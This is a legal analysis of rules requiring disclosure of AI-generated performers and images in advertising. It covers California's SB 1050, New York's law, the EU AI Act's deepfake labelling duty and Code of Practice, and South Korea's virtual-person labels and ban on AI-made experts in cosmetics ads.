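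An older California law may make unlabelled ads easier to catch. The California AI Transparency Act now requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to embed machine-readable marking in the images, video and audio those systems produce. From 1 January 2027, the day SB 1050 is due to start, large online platforms must let users see this marking where it exists. The marking doesn't satisfy SB 1050, which requires a disclosure that a reasonable consumer would notice. But a prosecutor could use it to show that an ad's presenter was AI-generated, and a brand that reads it has actual knowledge under New York's law.

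### The objections to SB 1050

A coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The coalition included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Motion Picture Association. The 4As, the Association of National Advertisers and the American Advertising Federation opposed it outright. Their main objection was that the duty applies whether or not an ad is deceptive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *SB 1050 (Ashby)*, a final appeal to legislators, described the bill as a broad labelling mandate on "advertisements that deceive no one".

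The coalition proposed requiring a label only where the synthetic performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material claim or characteristic of the product. That would have made the law nearly redundant, because an ad that deceives buyers about the product is already unlawful in California, and a label seldom cures the deception. The coalition argued more persuasively that if every synthetic passer-by needs a notice, people may learn to ignore notices, including those on fake doctors. Experiments can test this claim.

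Supporters gave several reasons for labelling ads that make no false claim. SAG-AFTRA argued that people "deserve to know who is selling to them", and that disclosure gives advertisers and consumers a clear choice about replacing human performers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis added that synthetic performers can look flawless in ways that no real person can, and that some shoppers may want to know whether a company hires actors. The concern about flawless looks fits the law badly, because it applies equally to heavily retouched photographs of real models, which mostly need no label. The point about shoppers' choices is stronger, and matches Warren's view in the *Colgate* case that sellers may not lie to get around a preference, even one they find irrational. But an advertiser who uses a generated model without comment has not lied about her, so the new statute has to require disclosure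 where deception law doesn't.

The act expressly does not restrict the creation or distribution of synthetic content, so the bill's author, Senator Angelique Ashby, was wrong to say at the signing that it was "disallowing AI to replace real people".

Industry also objected to private lawsuits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), expected public prosecutors to bring almost all cases, because a private plaintiff must have lost money through the violation. This answer is reasonable, since someone who bought a dress after seeing it on a generated model would find it hard to trace a loss to the missing notice if the dress is as shown. Some risk remains because a company may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of fighting it.

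The coalition asked for 30 days to correct a missing label before anyone could sue, and for a $25,000 cap on penalties. At $2,500 per violation, ten violations would reach the cap. The cap would make little difference to a careful small business, but it would let a national brand keep breaking the rule for a relatively small sum. The correction period is a more modest request, because honest mistakes are likely when a company runs hundreds of versions of an ad. But many online campaigns finish within 30 days, so the first violation would often have gone unpenalized.

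Legislators refused both requests but accepted others. They narrowed the bill from "artificial intelligence, machine learning, or computational techniques" in early versions to generative AI alone in the signed law. They dropped a rule that the label must appear close to the performer, added an exemption for accessibility features and limited the liability of media. They also added the "prominently" test, though CCIA complained that the test's definition was too broad to mean much.

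The bill's coverage of audio, by contrast, expanded. In early June it still excluded audio-only advertisements, and TechNet (2026) argued that including "voice" in the definition was inconsistent with that exclusion. The coalition wanted legislators to delete "voice", but on 11 June they resolved the inconsistency by adding audio advertisements to the bill instead. CCIA later objected that a spoken notice uses up scarce airtime in a radio spot. That is true, but an invented voice is also harder to recognise without a picture. Shortly after the signing, MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reported the industry's complaint that the law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech".

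### Hard cases

Suppose a jeweller generates a video of a hand turning a watch towards the camera. Croke Fairchild call it unresolved whether a hand alone gives the impression of a human performer under New York's law. In California the hand is prominent because it demonstrates the product in the foreground. Legislators did not grant the coalition's request to exempt a synthetic hand "faithfully modeling the advertised product". California also accepts a voice as a performer, so it would be odd to require a whole body. The video should carry a notice in both states.

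A generated crowd behind a real actor raises disclosure problems mainly in New York, where the law does not distinguish featured performers from extras. Read literally, the law requires disclosure for even one generated passer-by, although a court might decide that someone crossing the street isn't performing. In California, most background figures fall outside the "prominently" test. But a background figure can still meet the test in the third way, by reacting to the commercial message. If the crowd cheers when the announcer names the product, the ad probably needs a label.

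In motion capture, an actor wears sensors and software transfers the movements to a digital figure. If the figure is a dragon, neither New York's law nor California's applies. If it looks like a real person but viewers can't recognise the actor, it seems to fall under New York's definition, which includes performances that a software algorithm has reproduced or modified. California's definition covers it only if generative AI made at least part of the figure. Advertisers should word the notice carefully in such cases, because one of California's two model phrases, "no human performer is depicted", could mislead viewers about the actor's role.

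Neither law covers a real model whose skin an editor has smoothed, as long as she is recognisable. The statutes don't specify who must be able to recognise her. Most models are unknown to the public, so the sensible test is whether people who know her would. Otherwise, almost every retouched photograph of an unknown model in New York might need a notice. A photograph might still need one if the editor changes her face so much that her friends wouldn't recognise her. On this reading, an advertiser who keeps a customer's true words but gives the customer a new face to protect their privacy has made a synthetic performer.

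Advertisers often dub a film and then use AI to match the speaker's lips to the new language. Croke Fairchild think New York's translation exclusion may not cover this, because the software changes the picture as well as the words, and they regard the exclusion as the provision most likely to be misapplied. This doubt matters less where the speaker is still recognisable, because a recognisable person is not a synthetic performer. An ad showing Matthew McConaughey speaking Portuguese, for example, does not need the exclusion. The exclusion matters when the dubbing replaces an actor's voice with an invented one. In California that voice would be a synthetic performer delivering the message, and the ad would need no disclosure only if the AI did nothing beyond translation or accessibility. New lines written for the local market would go beyond that.

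Davis+Gilbert told agencies in its *AI Legal Updates* (2025) that New York's disclosure duty applies to them as well as to their clients. Croke Fairchild read the law more narrowly, and the text supports that reading, because it places the duty on someone who deals in a property or service and makes an advertisement for it. Guess deals in dresses, whereas its agency, Seraphinne Vallora, deals in images, so the agency would owe the duty only when advertising itself.

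California's law applies to any person who "create[s] and cause[s] to be published" the advertisement. An agency that makes a film and buys the airtime does both. But if the agency only delivers a file, and the brand only commissions it and buys the space, each can argue that it did only one of the two. A court would probably treat commissioning an ad as creating it rather than conclude that nobody is responsible. The brand could still argue against that reading, because a June draft of the same bill referred in another clause to an entity that "creates or causes the creation of" an advertisement, so the drafters could have used the wider wording here.

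For now, the contract between the advertiser and the agency has to settle who adds the notice to each version and who pays if it is missing. The agency should also state which people and voices in the finished work are synthetic. Companies that have signed SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract must check that too, because according to Davis+Gilbert it discourages using synthetic performers mainly to save on talent costs, whether or not the ad carries a label.

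### The federal order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, hours after Governor Hochul signed New York's law, President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. Congress had failed earlier that year to agree on a moratorium on state AI laws. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute, so this one relies on lawsuits and pressure on states. According to Davis+Gilbert, the order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance for unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce. It also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 2026 and made states with such laws ineligible for certain federal funds, including broadband money.

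It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. It told the FTC to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's draft statement of July 2026 responds to that second instruction, but its argument hardly applies to a label on an advertisement. New York requires a seller to add a notice to the finished ad, without requiring any AI system to change what it produces.

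Whether the order was meant to cover laws like New York's is disputed, and the order faces legal challenges. At the end of August 2026, Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit directly challenging section 396-b. Davis+Gilbert had predicted in 2025 that some states might suspend their AI laws for fear of losing federal money. California instead passed SB 1050, with a final Senate vote of 40 to 0. Hawaii dropped its labelling duty, but its legislators did not link that decision to the order.

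Waiting for the federal government to remove the disclosure requirement is a poor bet for advertisers, because the notice costs little and New York's penalties have no stated maximum. Even if a federal challenge to section 396-b succeeded, the FTC's rule on fake testimonials would still apply, as would state laws requiring consent to use a real person's likeness.

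## The European Union's duty to label deepfakes

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a label on deepfakes. An image, recording or video is a deepfake if it is made or altered with AI, resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. As in New York, an AI-generated human model who silently holds up a bottle usually needs a label, and an AI-generated bottle may need one too.

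The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the fullest reading of that definition in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which take many of their examples from advertising. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that enforce Article 50. It published them on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duty to label began, and offers the official text on its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

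### A mark for machines and a label for people

Article 50 puts one duty on the companies that supply generative AI and another on the businesses that use it.

Article 50(2) requires a provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market, to mark the system's images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format. The provider must also give people a way to detect the mark. The method must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' methods, as far as technically feasible.

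Under Article 50(4), a deployer (a professional user) must tell the audience that a deepfake is artificial. People must be able to see or hear this notice without any tool. An agency that makes a film with a video generator therefore can't rely on the watermark the generator's provider put in the file.

The duty to mark covers far more material than the duty to label. One of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated advertisement in which mice argue in human language about the best cheese. The provider of the AI system must mark the film, because marking applies to almost everything a generative system produces. The cheese maker's agency does not have to label it, because nobody will think the scene is real. Light retouching requires neither a mark nor a label. A provider need not mark a picture in which AI has only slightly corrected the colour or removed dust spots, but it must mark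 one in which AI has changed the shape of somebody's body.

Article 50(4) also covers AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Advertising copy and product descriptions are normally exempt, but the European Commission excludes copy with claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability from that exemption. An AI-written paragraph on what a cream does for eczema could therefore need a notice. The advertiser can avoid the notice if a competent person reviews the substance, including the facts, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing the text. A spell-check is not enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI rewrites the text after the reviewer approves it. The review should add little work for a careful advertiser, which needs evidence for health claims anyway.

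### Brand or agency

A company is a deployer if it takes responsibility for the decision to use AI and for how it is used, even if it does not operate the software itself. The European Commission gives the example of a company that commissions an advertisement but does not decide or control whether and how the agency uses AI. That company is not a deployer, so the agency must label the advertisement. New York's law probably puts the duty on the brand instead. If the same film were shown in Paris and New York, the agency could have to provide the European label and the brand the New York notice.

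The Commission does not say how much involvement turns a client into a deployer. A client that requests an AI-generated model instead of a casting session seems to be deciding whether and how to use AI. It is less clear whether approving the finished pictures counts as such a decision. A brand whose own marketing department generates the images is plainly a deployer. An agency's employees and the freelancers who work under its control are not separate deployers.

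The labelling duty covers a company outside the EU if it foresees that people in the EU will see its deepfake, for example because it posts the ad on the open internet. It does not cover the company if the ad reaches the EU through channels the company could not foresee or control. Broadcasters and platforms that only carry an advertisement are not deployers, although the largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act. The Commission expects deployers to take reasonable steps, such as agreeing contract terms with distributors, so that the label is still there when the audience sees the ad.

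People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to label deepfakes. Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally, so a paid influencer who generates a sponsored clip can't claim this exemption.

### Dates and fines

The duty to label deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026, without a grace period. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), providers had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August, while newer systems had to comply at once. An agency that used an older generator in September might have received an unmarked file, but it still had to label the finished ad if the ad was a deepfake.

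The extra four months came from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation left the duty to label deepfakes as it was, but it postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by a year or more. That postponement led many people to say that the EU had delayed the AI Act, which is misleading, as the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out.

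It is less clear whether a deepfake needs a label if an agency made it in July and first showed it in September. The European Commission says in the guidelines that a deepfake generated before 2 August needs no label, whereas for text the date of publication counts. The Commission's earlier questions and answers, *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), exempted only deepfakes "generated and already made available" before that date. The guidelines are later and fuller, so the case for exempting the ad is stronger. Labelling it is still easier, unless it is already on printed packaging, which the Commission does not expect anyone to change.

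A company that breaks Article 50 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A brand with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises the limit is whichever figure is lower, so an agency with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. The Digital Omnibus extended this lower limit to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a medium-sized enterprise.

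These fines are maximums, and the authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and whether it was negligent or deliberate. National market surveillance authorities, which also check compliance with product rules, supervise advertisers and agencies. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. The Commission's AI Office supervises marking when a provider has built its system on its own general-purpose model.

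### The four-part test

The European Commission splits the definition of a deepfake into four conditions, all of which must hold.

To count as a deepfake, content must first resemble its subject. The Commission asks for a high level of similarity but not an exact copy, and says the deployer should judge this by comparing the distinctive features of the subject and the image.

The second condition is that the subject must be "existing". The Commission counts anyone or anything that exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. This includes a believable invented woman, although on an ordinary reading she does not resemble an existing person. The Commission reasons that Article 50 is meant to reduce deception, and a believable invention can be a major source of it. This argument is good on the law's purpose but weaker on its wording, because "existing" then excludes only the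 impossible, such as dragons or elephants driving cars. A company fined over an invented model could ask a court to give the word more weight. Until a court does, an advertiser should assume that a figure like the Guess model counts. The Commission's reading covers both invented people and recognisable real ones, whereas New York's and Hawaii's laws each cover only one kind.

The third condition, that the subject be a person, object, place, entity or event, covers nearly everything that can appear in an advertisement. Objects include consumer goods and buildings, entities include animals, and events include scenes in which somebody uses a service.

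Most disputes will therefore be about the fourth condition, that the content would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. The Commission takes "authentic" to mean that the content is what it purports to be in its source or the way it was made, for example that real people took part in it, and "truthful" to mean that it is factually correct. Because the two words are joined by "or", content that falsely appears to be either one meets the condition. An advertisement that shows a dress accurately but on an AI-generated model falsely appears authentic, because viewers will think that a real woman posed for the camera.

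The test is objective and depends on whether the audience would mistake the content for real. Unlike in New York, the deployer's intentions don't matter. An agency can therefore have to label a figure it thought was obviously artificial, while a badly failed attempt at realism may not need a label.

The deployer also has to consider everyone who is reasonably likely to see the content, including children, older people and people who know little about AI. Fooling these groups may be enough to make the content a deepfake. This test is stricter than the average-consumer test in EU consumer law. The maker of a television commercial should assume that children and older people will see it. The deployer doesn't have to consider strangers who pass the content on beyond its intended channels, so for a video in a corporate newsletter, it can consider only the newsletter's readers.

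A photorealistic image is more likely to count as a deepfake, but its context can keep it from being one. Cinema audiences expect special effects, so an AI-generated background in a film is unlikely to deceive them, although the Commission thinks a fully generated actor would.

### Advertisements on each side of the line

The Commission's clearest advertising example of a deepfake is an AI-generated video of a celebrity influencer in a promotion. The test makes no exception for celebrities who have agreed to the video. Coca-Cola's AI version of José Mourinho would fit the description, since viewers could think he had performed in the film.

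An AI-generated picture of a product is also a deepfake if it can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, even if no person appears in it. The European Commission mentions pictures in advertisements or on packaging that make a product look more appealing or better made than it is. An AI-generated picture that makes a burger look plumper than the one sold would qualify, but a photograph made without AI that exaggerates the burger in the same way might not need a label under this article.

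Other examples need no label, such as the talking mice, which could not exist in nature and so fail the second condition. But if the cheese in the film is also AI-generated and looks creamier than the real cheese, the example of the improved product applies to the cheese. If the mice only nibbled silently in a realistic kitchen, they would be plausible animals, and the agency would have to consider whether viewers would take the scene for real footage.

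A real car on an AI-generated background is not a deepfake either, as long as the advertisement isn't likely to mislead people about the car and its use. The Commission takes the same view of several common edits in product advertising, such as extending a background, replacing it "for clearly aesthetic purposes" and arranging pictures of existing products together, because they normally make little difference to whether people find the product and the ad believable. The rule is sensible, but the condition matters. An ad that used AI to show the car halfway up a rocky slope it could not climb would probably mislead people about what the car can do.

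By the same reasoning, a travel company that generates the beach behind a hotel should not rely on the example of the car, because the beach is part of what the hotel sells, whereas it is only a setting for the car.

Small changes to people are harder to classify. The Commission lists "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" among the edits that may be too minor to create a deepfake, but does not say whether "cosmetic" refers to the picture or to the person's face. Smoothing a shirt collar is surely minor, but using AI to slim a real model probably is not, particularly in an advertisement for a diet product. The Commission also treats altered body shape as a substantial change when it explains the provider's duty to mark.

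### Why most advertisements don't count as creative works

Article 50(4) sets a lighter disclosure rule for deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film with a de-aged actor, for instance, could carry the notice in the information that accompanies it. Advertising agencies might claim that this rule covers everything they make because they consider their work creative.

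The European Commission's reading of the word "evidently" mostly rules out that option. The audience must be able to see that the work belongs to one of these categories, and anything ambiguous gets the standard label. Content that is recognisably and exclusively informative or commercial doesn't qualify. A deepfake that is both informative and creative is treated as informative.

In one of the Commission's examples, simulated people in a video styled like a teleshopping channel use a product in an AI-generated scene to persuade viewers to buy it. In another, a realistic synthetic influencer tests a real sponsored product in a video that only shows the product's functions. Both videos need the full label because viewers would take them for demonstrations, even though someone wrote a script and chose a set for each.

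The Commission accepts that an advertisement can be evidently creative or fictional in particular cases, but it gives no example. A good example is probably a perfume commercial that tells a love story and hardly mentions the perfume. Viewers understand that the story is invented, and they learn nothing about the product that could count as information.

An advertiser could also challenge the guidelines on this point. The act doesn't mention commercial content, and the Commission defines creative works as those that involve creative choices, as most commercials do. But the lighter regime exists to protect artistic freedom and the enjoyment of a work, and few people watch teleshopping demonstrations for enjoyment. A court would probably side with the Commission on the synthetic influencer, but it might be more lenient toward commercials that resemble short films.

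### Labelled and still unlawful

The improved product picture in the example counts as a deepfake because it can mislead people about the product. But the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading people about products, and an AI label seldom corrects a false impression of the goods. An advertiser could still read the example as permission to make a product look better than it is, as long as the ad carries an AI label.

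The European Commission rules this out by treating the two tests as separate. In a footnote to the fourth condition, it says that the false appearance that makes content a deepfake is a separate concept from deception under the directive. It also says that the duty to label does not permit deepfakes that are unlawful under other rules, such as misleading advertising. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by experts, likewise describes the label as informing people about the artificial origin of content, not about whether they can trust it.

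Keeping the tests separate makes sense because their results can differ. Unlike the directive, Article 50 can cover an ad that fools only the more gullible part of the audience and has no effect on what people buy. Suppose a pottery generates a picture of a mug with a slightly glossier glaze than the real one. Some people would think the gloss was real, so the picture may be a deepfake, but few would probably refuse the mug if they knew. The pottery can use the picture if it labels it, whereas WiggyDog's puppy would be unlawful with any label.

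Labelling and legality are not quite separate. In a passage on how platforms should handle reports of illegal content, the Commission says that a label should not influence whether the content is judged legal. But under the directive, a court looks at an advertisement's overall presentation, which includes any notice on the picture. A prominent notice reading "AI-generated, actual glaze is matt" could change what people believe about the mug. The Commission's statement is best read as denying that a label gives immunity, rather than as telling courts to ignore what the label says.

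The guidelines also leave a gap on accurate pictures. If the pottery generates an image that matches the mug exactly, the Commission's example implies that it needs no label, because the example covers only pictures that can mislead about the product. But people may well believe they are looking at a photograph, and the Commission says that authenticity concerns how content was made, which suggests that a label is needed. The example is more specific, and it would be odd to label a faithful rendering when most shoppers care only about the mug. Still, an advertiser who relies on the example should keep evidence that the picture is accurate, such as a photograph of the product beside the rendering.

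Labelling a deepfake doesn't remove the need for consent from the person it depicts. An advertiser who clones a real person must also comply with data protection law and national rules on the use of someone's face or voice.

### What signing the Code of Practice does

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice with the AI Office's help, and it was published on 10 June 2026. Its first section is for providers and its second is for deployers, who commit to using an "AI" icon or an equivalent label. The experts finished before the Commission had settled the definition of a deepfake. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) noted that the Commission's guidelines were still a draft two weeks later.

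Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures to show that they comply with Article 50. The authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce fines for those that do. Signatories can also expect fewer requests for information.

Under the Code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned clients that signing is no safe harbour, because national authorities can still investigate what a signatory does. Signing also commits a company to every commitment in a section. An agency that signs the deployers' section must document how it labels, make staff and contractors aware of the rules, and review substantiated reports of missing labels. These tasks are lighter for small firms.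 A signatory may withdraw, but then loses the benefits of signing.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must be ready to explain its own measures, and the European Commission says the company may have to compare them with those in the Code. The Code is therefore a benchmark for non-signatories too, and signing mainly spares a company from having to defend a different method to a national authority. A brand that leaves all decisions about AI to its agency isn't a deployer and has no reason to sign, although it may reasonably ask whether its agency has signed.

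By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the list kept by the European Commission (2026). The providers' section had 103 signatories and the deployers' section 219, so 56 organisations signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed only as providers. They have therefore promised to mark their systems' output, but they must show in some other way that they properly label any deepfakes in their own advertisements. Synthesia, which sells AI video presenters, also signed as a provider. The list does not include the voice company ElevenLabs, or Adobe and Midjourney, whose image generators are popular with designers.

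Few large advertising companies have signed. Dentsu, the Japanese advertising group, signed the deployers' section, as did seven McCann agencies and seven offices of the media agency Universal Media, all in south-eastern European cities such as Belgrade, Skopje and Zagreb. WPP, Publicis and Havas do not appear among the signatories. The brands that signed include the jeweller Bulgari, the airline Lufthansa and the German department store Breuninger. Resemble AI, whose detector found so few disclosures in Meta's ads, signed both sections.

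## Labelling rules in South Korea, China and India

In South Korea, advertisers must label a computer-generated person who recommends a product. Since 27 November 2026, cosmetics sellers have not been allowed to use AI-generated experts who could mislead buyers, and similar bans for food and drugs are taking effect in stages. In China and India, AI services and online platforms are responsible for much of the labelling, and the rules apply to advertisers mainly when they upload a file.

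### South Korea's label for virtual persons

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) enforces the Fair Labeling and Advertising Act, which bans false, exaggerated and deceptive advertisements. Its guidelines on applying the act to endorsements recognised four kinds of endorser (consumers, celebrities, experts and organisations) until 1 June 2026, when the KFTC added virtual persons. According to the law firm Lee & Ko, writing for Chambers, an advertiser must now clearly disclose that such a figure is virtual, either beside the figure for as long as it is on screen or at the start of a written post.

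According to *AI 가상인물 표시의무를 도입한 『추천·보증 등에 관한 표시·광고심사지침』 개정안 행정예고* (2026), a note on the proposal by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, the April draft defined a virtual person as a fictional person, generated with AI or similar technology, who is hard to distinguish from a real one. A cartoon animal that recommends a product would therefore need no label. The firm counts invented consumers, celebrities and experts as virtual persons.

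In South Korea, the figure must also endorse something to need a label. A silent AI-generated model shown with a bottle usually needs one in New York and the EU, but might not in South Korea. This exception is narrow, since viewers might take her for a satisfied user. Shin & Kim advise companies to check their existing advertisements for AI-generated models of any kind and label them.

The definition fits a consenting celebrity's digital replica badly. José Mourinho is not fictional, and the opinion his AI version expresses may well be his own. Still, the KFTC aimed the change at advertisements made with deepfake technology, so a brand that advertised with such a replica in South Korea would be wise to label it.

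### Who answers for a missing label

According to Shin & Kim's *공정거래 관점에서 본 ｢추천·보증 등에 관한 표시·광고심사지침」개정안 행정예고* (2026), South Korea's Fair Labeling and Advertising Act applies to businesses, and the advertiser bears the final responsibility even if an influencer or a virtual person delivers the message. The firm adds that a business is liable for damages even if it was not at fault, and that a court may estimate the loss where consumers can't easily prove it. A South Korean brand therefore can't defend against a damages claim by saying it didn't know how its agency made the ad. New York's law, by contrast, applies only to an advertiser with actual knowledge of the synthetic performer.

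The draft may also cover influencers and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *Fair Trade Commission closes consultation on amendment to guidelines* (2026) describes it as applying to advertisers, influencers and others engaged in endorsement advertising. An influencer who sells posts for a living may well count as a business too.

According to BKL's *AI Virtual Personas in Advertising* (2026), another law firm's briefing, a sponsored post with a virtual person needs both the label and the older notice that the post is paid for.

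### Labelled and still deceptive

Kim (2026), in *Don't Be Fooled by AI Doctors... Ads Must Now Label 'Virtual Figures'*, reports the KFTC's position that an advertisement with a labelled virtual person can still be misleading if it falsely presents a recommendation as the result of real use. Lee & Ko give the example of a generated customer in a before-and-after testimonial that exaggerates what the product does.

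It is less clear whether a virtual person may speak a real customer's words. In the United States, the FTC's Guides do not rule this out, provided the virtual person's appearance does not misrepresent the customer. Under the South Korean text, a claim of personal experience is a problem when its content does not match the facts, so an advertiser with a genuine review could argue that the content is true. Shin & Kim and BKL take the stricter view that a virtual person has no body and cannot use anything, so a line such as "I tried it myself" is false even if a real customer said it first.

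The stricter view is safer, and an advertiser can satisfy it by having the virtual presenter describe a customer's experience in the third person. The presenter can say that a customer reported softer skin after a month, as long as a customer did and the advertiser has evidence that the product works.

On 22 October 2026 the KFTC published a second draft covering advertisements for AI products and advertisements made with AI. According to 류 (2026) in *공정위, ‘AI 워싱’ 광고 기준 마련…가상후기·딥페이크도 판단 대상*, the draft contains 16 worked cases and will not be legally binding. In one case, an AI-generated plastic surgeon promotes an ordinary food as if it removed ageing cells and made the body younger. In another, a deepfake impersonates a real investment expert and promises high returns without evidence. The KFTC thinks the investment advertisement could be both false and deceptive.

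The October draft also covers images without an endorser. The main question is whether consumers are likely to mistake the image for a real person, product or result. A generated background unconnected with the product may have little influence on a purchase, but an advertiser who makes an image look like the product's actual performance should clearly disclose the use of AI. This is close to the European Commission's view of the car on a generated background, and to Warren's distinction in *Colgate* between using a mock-up as a prop and using it as proof. The draft would also cover the silent model if she were wearing the foundation. The comment period ended on 11 November, and the KFTC planned to consult other ministries before adopting the final text.

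### Evidence before the advertisement runs

On 23 June 2026 the KFTC proposed requiring businesses to hold evidence for claims about AI before they advertise. The proposal covers claims about AI in the product, such as "made safer through AI technology", whether or not the advertisement itself contains synthetic media.

Businesses in South Korea already have to prove factual claims about a product's performance, safety and direct effects on the body when the KFTC asks, normally within 15 days. If a generated presenter says that a cream reduces wrinkles, the KFTC can demand the evidence. The proposal would expressly name AI and other new technology in a notice that the KFTC had not substantively revised since 2015. It would also cut the longest extension after events such as a natural disaster from 30 days to 15.

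The larger change is that the KFTC could order a business that missed the deadline to stop running the advertisement until the evidence arrived. The agency would not first have to show that the claim was false, which is an advantage when the claim is about what software does inside a machine. The power would help less against short campaigns, because a seller could run an advertisement for two weeks and take it down before the deadline.

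Comments closed on 13 July, and the proposal then needed a vote by the full commission. Lee & Ko expected it to pass. Advertisers should keep the evidence whether or not it passes, since they already bear the burden of proof.

### The ban on AI-made experts

South Korea has stricter rules for AI-made experts in cosmetics advertisements than for other virtual people. An amendment to the Cosmetics Act, promulgated on 26 May 2026 and in force since 27 November, bans some of these advertisements outright. The ban applies to AI-generated sound, images or video that people would find difficult to distinguish from the real thing, and that could mislead consumers into believing that a doctor, pharmacist, university professor or other relevant expert recommends, certifies, guarantees or uses the cosmetic (ChemRadar, *South Korea Amends the Cosmetics Act to Prohibit Misleading Advertisements*, 2026).

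The cosmetics amendment came in a package that also changed the laws on food and drugs. The Korea Times' *Korea to ban ads on food, drugs, cosmetics featuring AI-generated experts* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety had revised its regulations under these laws, and that the changes would take effect in stages from 27 November. Violators may have to suspend their business, or their advertising and sales. For a small online shop, a suspension could easily cost more than New York's $1,000 penalty for a first missing notice.

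The ban is narrower than some descriptions suggest. Economist Korea's *AI Doctor Ads Banned”...MFDS, Tightens Labeling and Advertising Regulations* reports that the package bans advertising food and medicine with AI-generated images, but the cosmetics text, at least, does not ban such images. An advertisement may still show a generated model wearing a lipstick, or a generated customer recommending it if the advertisement is labelled and stays within the limits on experience claims.

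The amendment leaves open whether the ban covers labelled advertisements. If an AI-generated dermatologist recommends a serum beside the words "virtual person", the seller could argue that the advertisement does not mislead anyone in the way the act describes, because nobody who reads the notice will believe the dermatologist is real. ChemRadar's summary gives this argument some support, because its examples of unfair advertising include AI-made medical authorities used "without disclosure".

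Labelling an advertisement probably doesn't exempt it from the ban. The KFTC's guidelines had already required the label for almost six months when the ban began, so the ban would add little beyond heavier penalties if a label were enough to avoid it. South Korea's cosmetics rules had also long restricted advertisements suggesting that doctors or pharmacists recommend a product. Under the seller's argument, a labelled imitation of a dermatologist could make recommendations that a real one could not.

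### A ban or a label

One argument for a ban is that a label may not undo the impression an invented doctor makes. In *‘AI 의사’ 표시 의무화, 공염불 될라* (김, 2026), a newspaper column whose headline warns that compulsory labels on "AI doctors" may prove empty, the columnist describes believing a calm doctor in a white gown who recommended a health supplement on a phone screen, and only later finding out that the doctor did not exist. A label would have corrected that belief if the columnist had noticed it. But a viewer can read "virtual person" and still come away with the impression that doctors favour the supplement, because the advertisement still shows the gown and uses medical vocabulary.

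A ban also does little harm to honest advertisers. An expert's recommendation is useful to a buyer because it draws on training and judgement, which a generated expert lacks. A seller with good evidence can publish it.

Finally, a ban is simpler to apply because officials do not have to decide whether a notice was large enough or shown for long enough. If an advertisement shows a generated pharmacist praising a cream, they must still establish that the figure came from an AI system, which is getting harder, and that viewers could mistake it for a real pharmacist.

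The main advantage of a label over a ban is that it can cover many more advertisements without prohibiting harmless ones. Few people would want to outlaw every invented model, so New York, California and the EU could hardly have banned the much wider categories their labelling rules cover. Even a ban limited to generated experts may needlessly catch some uses, such as a generated pharmacist who accurately explains how often to reapply sunscreen. If viewers take that as a pharmacist's recommendation of the brand, the ban could apply even though the advice is sound.

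A ban also encourages sellers to look for ways around it. It is debatable whether "other experts" includes a generated yoga teacher or a "skin coach" with no stated profession. A seller can also replace the doctor with a generated grandmother who praises the product, and she needs only a label as long as she does not claim to have used it. The new prohibition concerns only AI, so other rules have to cover an actor in a white coat, who may mislead viewers just as well.

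Neither approach does much about a seller who hides behind a disposable account. For businesses that can be found and suspended, South Korea's combination is sensible. It bans synthetic figures whose only use is to lend false authority and requires labels on the others. California's industry coalition worried that people would learn to ignore notices if they appeared everywhere. With a ban on fake doctors, protection in the most dangerous case at least doesn't depend on people reading the notices.

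### The general labelling duty has not become law

The labelling duty the South Korean government announced in December 2025 went further than the KFTC's rule. It did not depend on an endorsement, and it would have barred platform users from removing the labels. Kim reported for the Associated Press that officials wanted to amend the telecommunications act and related laws so the requirements could take effect in early 2026.

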